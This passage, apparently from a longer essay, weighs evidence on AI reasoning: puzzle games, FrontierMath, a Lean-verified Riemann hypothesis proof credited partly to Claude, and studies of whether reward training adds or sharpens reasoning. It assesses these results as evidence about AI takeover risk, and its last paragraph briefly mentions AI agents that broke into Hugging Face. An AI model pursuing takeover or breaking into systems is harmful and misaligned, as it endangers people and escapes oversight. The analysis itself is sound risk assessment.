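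Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. The test also uses only one person's puzzles, and The Decoder's report covers Opus 5, not GPT-6 Astra. Still, the result is the clearest sign in 2026 that how well a strong model finds rules can depend on how familiar they are. It is consistent with the earlier finding that Llama3-70B's general mechanism for simple rules still carried some information about particular words.

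People who have played many puzzle games are better at the next one, and that doesn't mean they can't reason. If Opus 5 learned to explore unfamiliar games by practising on others, it has learned something general, but it may have learned little that would help outside games. The danger a model poses also depends on which skills it can practise. Developers can easily write thousands of practice tasks in hacking, because a computer can check the result. They can't do that for overthrowing governments, so a system that relied on practice would be least prepared for the strategic part of a takeover.

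Cost is another reason for caution about comparisons with people. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% cost $18,817. Even if that had paid for one attempt at all 135 games, it would come to $139 a game, and the semi-private set contains only some of them. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The model needs less experience of a game than a typical person but costs at least several times as much. High costs limit who can use an ability, but the price of ARC-AGI-1 tasks fell so quickly that current costs are a poor reason to expect the ability to stay rare.

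### New mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems rule out memorized answers better than any puzzle set does, because nobody has written down a solution. Mathematicians can also check a proof without knowing how its author found it.

FrontierMath comes close to this. Epoch AI, a research organisation, commissioned its problems from mathematicians and keeps most of them private. The hardest group, Tier 4, has problems that may take a specialist weeks. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that month that the model then solved the last problem no AI system had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

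The two figures come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, and its new version of Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. OpenAI also paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, though Epoch says the company agreed not to train on them. Neither the corrections nor OpenAI's access could plausibly explain a rise of more than 90 points, but both are good reasons to prefer problems that nobody had solved.

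The word "open" can also be misleading. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists their status on a website. In October 2025, a vice-president of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which is a useful skill but almost pure recall.

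Models have since produced results that are much harder to dismiss. By July 2026, Alberto could treat refuting an Erdős conjecture as something to expect from a leading model. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that if a network stays connected when any one link is removed, one can draw loops through it so that every link lies on exactly two of them.

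In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One contains a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

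#### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of 1/2. The zeta function is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is another of the Clay Institute's seven problems, and many mathematicians consider it the most important open problem in their subject.

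Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Lean can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, but people still have to check that the code states the right problem and has no hidden assumptions, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. No one had verified the proof when that article was published.

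The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of existing mathematics, checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as certifying both the statement and the proof. They ran several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that the statement matches the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

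The files also prove the hypothesis for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions, though not for every function mathematicians have extended it to. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but that doesn't indicate doubt about the proof, because its rules first require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Claude could not have recalled this result, since there was no proof to remember. How much of the credit belongs to the model is less clear. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising approach, but also that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says he published the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He did not say which version of Claude he used, so it may not be one that the public can use.

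Lean can also reject a wrong step at once, which is possible in few other activities. Alpöge's work with AI came to more than 250,000 pages, which leaves room for an enormous number of failed attempts. Blind trial and error would never produce 17 million correct lines, so the work still required a good sense of what to try, but a system that can check every step can have many bad ideas and still succeed. The proof is therefore strong evidence of reasoning in a field with reliable checks, but much weaker evidence of the strategic judgement that a takeover would need.

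Mathematicians do not yet know what kind of reasoning the proof contains. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the methods, but extracting the ideas from so much code will take time. The proof might be an extraordinarily long combination of known techniques, or it might depend on a new concept. Spiegel argued that models trained on finished concepts do not learn to make new ones, and a new concept at the centre of this proof would be the most direct evidence against him so far.

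## Does a model's reasoning come from its data or from later training by reward?

The models that proved theorems and mastered ARC Prize's games had learned both from recorded data and by reward, so we can't tell from their success which of the two produced their reasoning. Claim B is only about recorded data. To test it, researchers can change the data and keep everything else the same, or compare a model before and after training by reward.

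### What different kinds of data teach

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained more than a hundred small language models on different mixtures of text. Most had three billion weights and learned from 30 billion pieces of text. After this text-only pretraining, the researchers connected each model to a ready-made network that converts pictures into numbers, then taught the model to answer questions about pictures. When models differed only in their text mixture, any difference in their scores had to come from the text.

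Training on code, mathematics and scientific writing helped a lot with questions about pictures that require reasoning, such as counting objects or solving visual IQ puzzles. Scores kept rising until such text made up about 75% of the training text. Descriptions of how things look also helped, but a small amount was enough. The best mixture in a systematic search had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

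The benefit for reasoning appeared with three different picture networks, which suggests that the language model itself had learned something general. But the benefit was small, with average scores in the search ranging only from 30.7% to 32.7%. Han and colleagues then trained two larger models on a trillion pieces of text each. The one trained on more code and mathematics scored 38.6% on picture questions, and the other scored 37.3%. Most of this gain came from recognising things and reading text in images. On the two groups of questions that need the most reasoning, that model led by only 0.7 and 0.3 points.

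The researchers also asked some models to explain their answers and had another language model judge the explanations. It found 4.5% of them sound when the pretraining text included no reasoning about code, and 9.5% when the text was all reasoning about code. These models are very weak by current standards, but the results show that training on written logic can improve reasoning about pictures. This fits Rothschild's view that people have already put much of the abstraction into text.

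Han and colleagues did not test the reverse, whether pictures, video or sound improve reasoning in text. One could test this by training two models on the same text, adding pictures, video and sound to the training of one, and asking both only written questions. The added data should make little difference if Rothschild is right, but it should help if LeCun is right about how much can be learned through sight, at least with a training method that makes good use of video.

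#### The same question in another form

As the ConceptARC puzzles showed, a model can fail a question because it has trouble perceiving it, even if its reasoning is good enough. Presenting the question in two forms helps to identify such cases. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved small mazes fairly well when researchers typed them out as characters but generally struggled with pictures of them, so a lack of planning ability can't fully explain its difficulty with the pictures.

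A similar test is to ask a model the same questions aloud and in writing. If it answers the written questions correctly but fails the spoken ones, its reasoning was good enough and the problem is how it handles sound. A voice assistant may also do worse because it must reply too quickly to write out a chain of thought. Doing worse on speech than on text is therefore poor evidence that audio cannot teach reasoning.

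#### Puzzles solved by making a video

The maze comparison comes from *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about Veo 3, Google DeepMind's video generator. Veo 3 turns a picture and a written instruction into an eight-second video. The researchers gave it a picture of a maze and asked for a video in which a red circle slides along the path to a green one. With ten tries per maze, Veo 3 found a correct route at least once in 78% of 5 by 5 mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which is about half a year older.

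With ten tries at each maze, a success rate of about one in seven per try would be enough to reach 78% if all the mazes were equally difficult. The wording of the instruction also mattered. In another task, completing a symmetrical pattern, the best and worst wordings differed by 40 points for familiar shapes and 64 points for random ones.

It is also unclear how much of the reasoning the video model does, because a language model rewrites each instruction before Veo 3 receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. But they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the maze and symmetry tasks from the picture alone, so Veo 3 probably contributed to those solutions.

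These results count against the idea that predicting video teaches a model only how things look. But Veo 3 follows written instructions, so it is not the system trained without language that Rothschild said would prove him wrong. Solving a small maze also requires much less abstraction than finding an unknown rule.

### One step of training by reward

*ReSyn* (2026) describes a typical step of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to one question, and a program called a verifier scores each correct answer 1 and each incorrect answer 0. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to favour the correct answers.

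The verifier might compare a number with the known solution or run a piece of code. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that such a program takes little compute, gives consistent results and is unaffected by flattery, whereas a model trained to imitate human raters has weaknesses that another model can exploit. But this only works for tasks with an answer a program can check, which rules out most open-ended requests.

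DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made the method famous in 2025. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it went straight from pretraining to training by reward, without first training the model on worked solutions. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), DeepSeek's reward system scored only whether the final answer was correct and whether the format was right, not the reasoning in between. The models nevertheless began to check their own work and reconsider their steps, and they did better on complex problems than models that had only imitated examples.

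Tang, Cao and colleagues (*Ring-Zero*, 2026) repeated this with a model of a trillion weights. After 3,600 steps, it scored 89% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, and 83% on the 2025 one. A model with 104 billion weights scored 72% and 64% after 5,200 steps of the same training. The contest problems were public, so some may have been in the pretraining data. But the gap between the two models shows that the result of training by reward depends heavily on the starting network.

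A formula helps to explain why. Let q be the probability that the original model gives a particular answer, and π the probability after training. Wu, Xuan and colleagues, whose experiments appear below, write the aim of the training as maximising the average of

R − (1/β) log(π / q)

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and a larger β makes the penalty weaker. In the ideal solution, the odds of a correct answer are e^β times as high as before. Suppose this factor is 100. A model that was right 2% of the time will then be right 67% of the time, but one that was right once in a million attempts will still be right only about once in 10,000.

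Real training differs from this ideal because it uses only a few attempts at each question, and many developers weaken or remove the penalty. Still, the model has to produce a correct answer before the algorithm can reward it.

### Counting attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem that it previously got wrong. It may have learned something new, or it may always have been able to find the answer occasionally. To tell the difference, researchers use **pass@k**, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

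1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, it will almost always seem unable to solve it when given only one. With 256 tries, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%.

Training can therefore raise a model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem and lower it when it gets many. For example, a model might start with a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems. If training raises that chance to 90% on 80 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 20, pass@1 rises from 2% to 72%, but pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 80%.

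### Does reward create reasoning or sharpen it?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared how well models solved mathematics, programming and picture problems before and after training by reward. The reward-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of scientific and mathematical problems, a model with 32 billion weights, given 128 attempts at each problem, solved about 9% more before the training than after it.

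Lucky guesses could explain some of this, since a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. So Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems the models had solved. The original model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 problems they checked in one set of school problems. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass all its tests.

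They concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already has but doesn't add fundamentally new reasoning. Six versions of the algorithm gave similar results. The researchers limited the claim to current methods and suggested that longer training or interaction with an environment might add new reasoning.

A group led by Mingjie Liu, with members at Nvidia, argued the opposite in *ProRL* (2025), claiming that prolonged training by reward expands the range of problems a model can solve. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) later tested the ProRL models with thousands of attempts per question on many tasks. Four members of this second group had also worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

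They compared the second ProRL model with the model it started from, question by question:

| Which model found a correct answer? | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 2,388 |
| Only the reward-trained model | 48 |
| Only the original model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

The results give some support to both sides. The reward-trained model solved some questions that the original never solved, as the ProRL team had claimed, but for each of these it failed between three and four that the original could solve. On one task, colouring a network so that no two linked points share a colour, an earlier ProRL model got 96% right at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the original. Both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. On a counting task, the ProRL model got 28% right with one attempt, compared with 4% for the original, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the original solved 40%.

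The gains that lasted are more interesting for claim B. One was in arc_1d, a set of ARC-like puzzles with a single-line grid, where the ProRL model stayed ahead even with the largest number of attempts.

However, a model that has "never solved" a problem might still solve it with more attempts. If it fails 8,192 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its chance of success per attempt is below about one in 2,700. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which training expands a model's abilities only if the trained model solves a problem that the original could not solve with unlimited attempts. But Wu and colleagues note that a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability above zero. Taken literally, the definition would mean that an untrained network can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Whether reward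 "creates" an ability therefore depends partly on how many attempts one considers reasonable.

#### Results from 2026

Newer experiments suggest that training by reward both discovers new skills and sharpens existing ones. Tang and colleagues found that early in their trillion-weight model's training by reward, the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) rose and then levelled off, while the share it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) kept climbing. They describe an early phase of discovery followed by a long phase of sharpening. But they also describe the discovered skills as dormant after pretraining, so even the discovery phase may partly consist of making rare behaviour common.

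*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable as training continued. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's, while training on problems the model often got right could lower it. The losses may therefore come from training a model on problems it can already solve, which developers can avoid.

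*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that ordinary training by reward can only exploit, preserve or destroy what the original model contains. It attributes the losses to small samples. If a model usually gives a wrong answer and only occasionally the right one, a few attempts may not include the right one, and training can push the model further towards the wrong one.

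#### New combinations of old skills

Pass@k counts solved problems, but a model can also learn something general that lets it solve new kinds of problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 5 and 7 can reach 22 with 3 × 5 + 7. A solution's structure is the pattern of which results are used in which later steps. After training by reward, models solved games with more numbers than they had practised on, and used structures that had not appeared in training. They remained weak on some structures, including some that needed no more levels of calculation than others they had mastered.

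This is a modest kind of abstraction, since the models already knew how to add and multiply. But most human reasoning also combines familiar steps in new ways, and if a combination is long enough, the original model may not find it in a realistic number of attempts.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning depends on both data and later training by reward. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Adding training by reward achieved much more than pretraining alone. It could reliably carry a skill into a new setting, but only if pretraining had included at least a little material from that setting. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, models did 10.8% better when the researchers added a stage of ordinary training on selected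 data before the reward stage.

### Why writing out the steps matters

Some of the improvement comes from letting the model write more before it answers, rather than from new data or rewards. Almost all large language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. To produce each word or part of a word, a transformer can do a huge number of calculations in parallel, but only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however long the question is.

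Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a list gives 1,000 swaps of the cups. The natural way to find the ball is to follow the swaps in order, since each position depends on the one before. A transformer that has to answer immediately may not have enough layers to do this. If it writes down the ball's position after every swap, it only has to read the last position and apply the next swap. The text serves as its memory, and the network runs again for every piece of text it writes.

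*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that nearly all known mathematical results limit transformers without a chain of thought to a class of problems called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Computer scientists suspect, but have not proved, that following the cups is outside this class. With an unlimited chain of thought, a transformer can imitate any computer program.

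Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied the cases between these extremes and found that a transformer's power grows with the number of steps it may write. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result: transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P if the number of steps can grow as a polynomial of the input's length, such as its square or cube. P contains all the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including finding the shortest route on a map.

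These theorems show what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, but not whether training will find that setting. They rule out one possible reason for claim B, that the network's design makes long reasoning impossible, but leave open whether recorded data can teach a model to use the extra steps well. Tang and colleagues report that their pretrained model rarely reasoned step by step, and that training by reward made it do so often. But when they doubled the space allowed for an answer in experiments with their smaller model, the average length nearly doubled while the results hardly improved. The model wrote more even on simple questions it could already answer.

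### What is left of claim B

If Yue and colleagues are right that reward only sharpens reasoning a model already has, that reasoning must have come from pretraining, which is impossible under claim B. If the ProRL team is right that reward adds new reasoning, claim B could still be true of recorded data alone, but it would give little reassurance about models that also learn by reward.

The evidence suggests that recorded data can teach some abstract reasoning. Pretrained models produced valid arguments for hard problems within a realistic number of attempts. Yue and colleagues also found that a model can solve more problems after **distillation**, in which it learns to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model. Wu and colleagues got a similar result when they trained the same model on the same problems in two ways. With 256 attempts, the model solved 63% of one test before either kind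 of training, 67% after imitating written solutions and 55% after training by reward. Learning from text therefore extended what the model could do. Training by reward gave better results only when the model had few attempts, so its benefit was to make the model more dependable.

A narrower version of claim B is harder to dismiss. A right answer found once in 256 attempts is useful only if somebody can recognise it. A model that has learned only from recordings may be able to solve a problem only some of the time, particularly if the task is long. None of these experiments shows that pretraining alone can produce reasoning as strong as that of the best current models, and nobody outside the companies can compare those models before and after training by reward.

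It has also become harder to separate the effects of data from those of reward. The ProRL models started from a model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's writing, so its "original" abilities came partly from DeepSeek-R1's training by reward. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach on a larger scale for Solar Open, a Korean and English model. After pretraining, the developers added a stage in which the model still learned to predict text, but about 80% of the text was synthetic, and much of that was reasoning written by other models. This is the training method claim B describes, but people did not write most of the text.

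Claim B no longer describes how developers make models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training by reward on checkable tasks became central to reasoning models between 2024 and 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had learned partly by reward. Anyone who argues that current methods cannot produce dangerous reasoning now has to explain why training on recordings and rewards together would not be enough.
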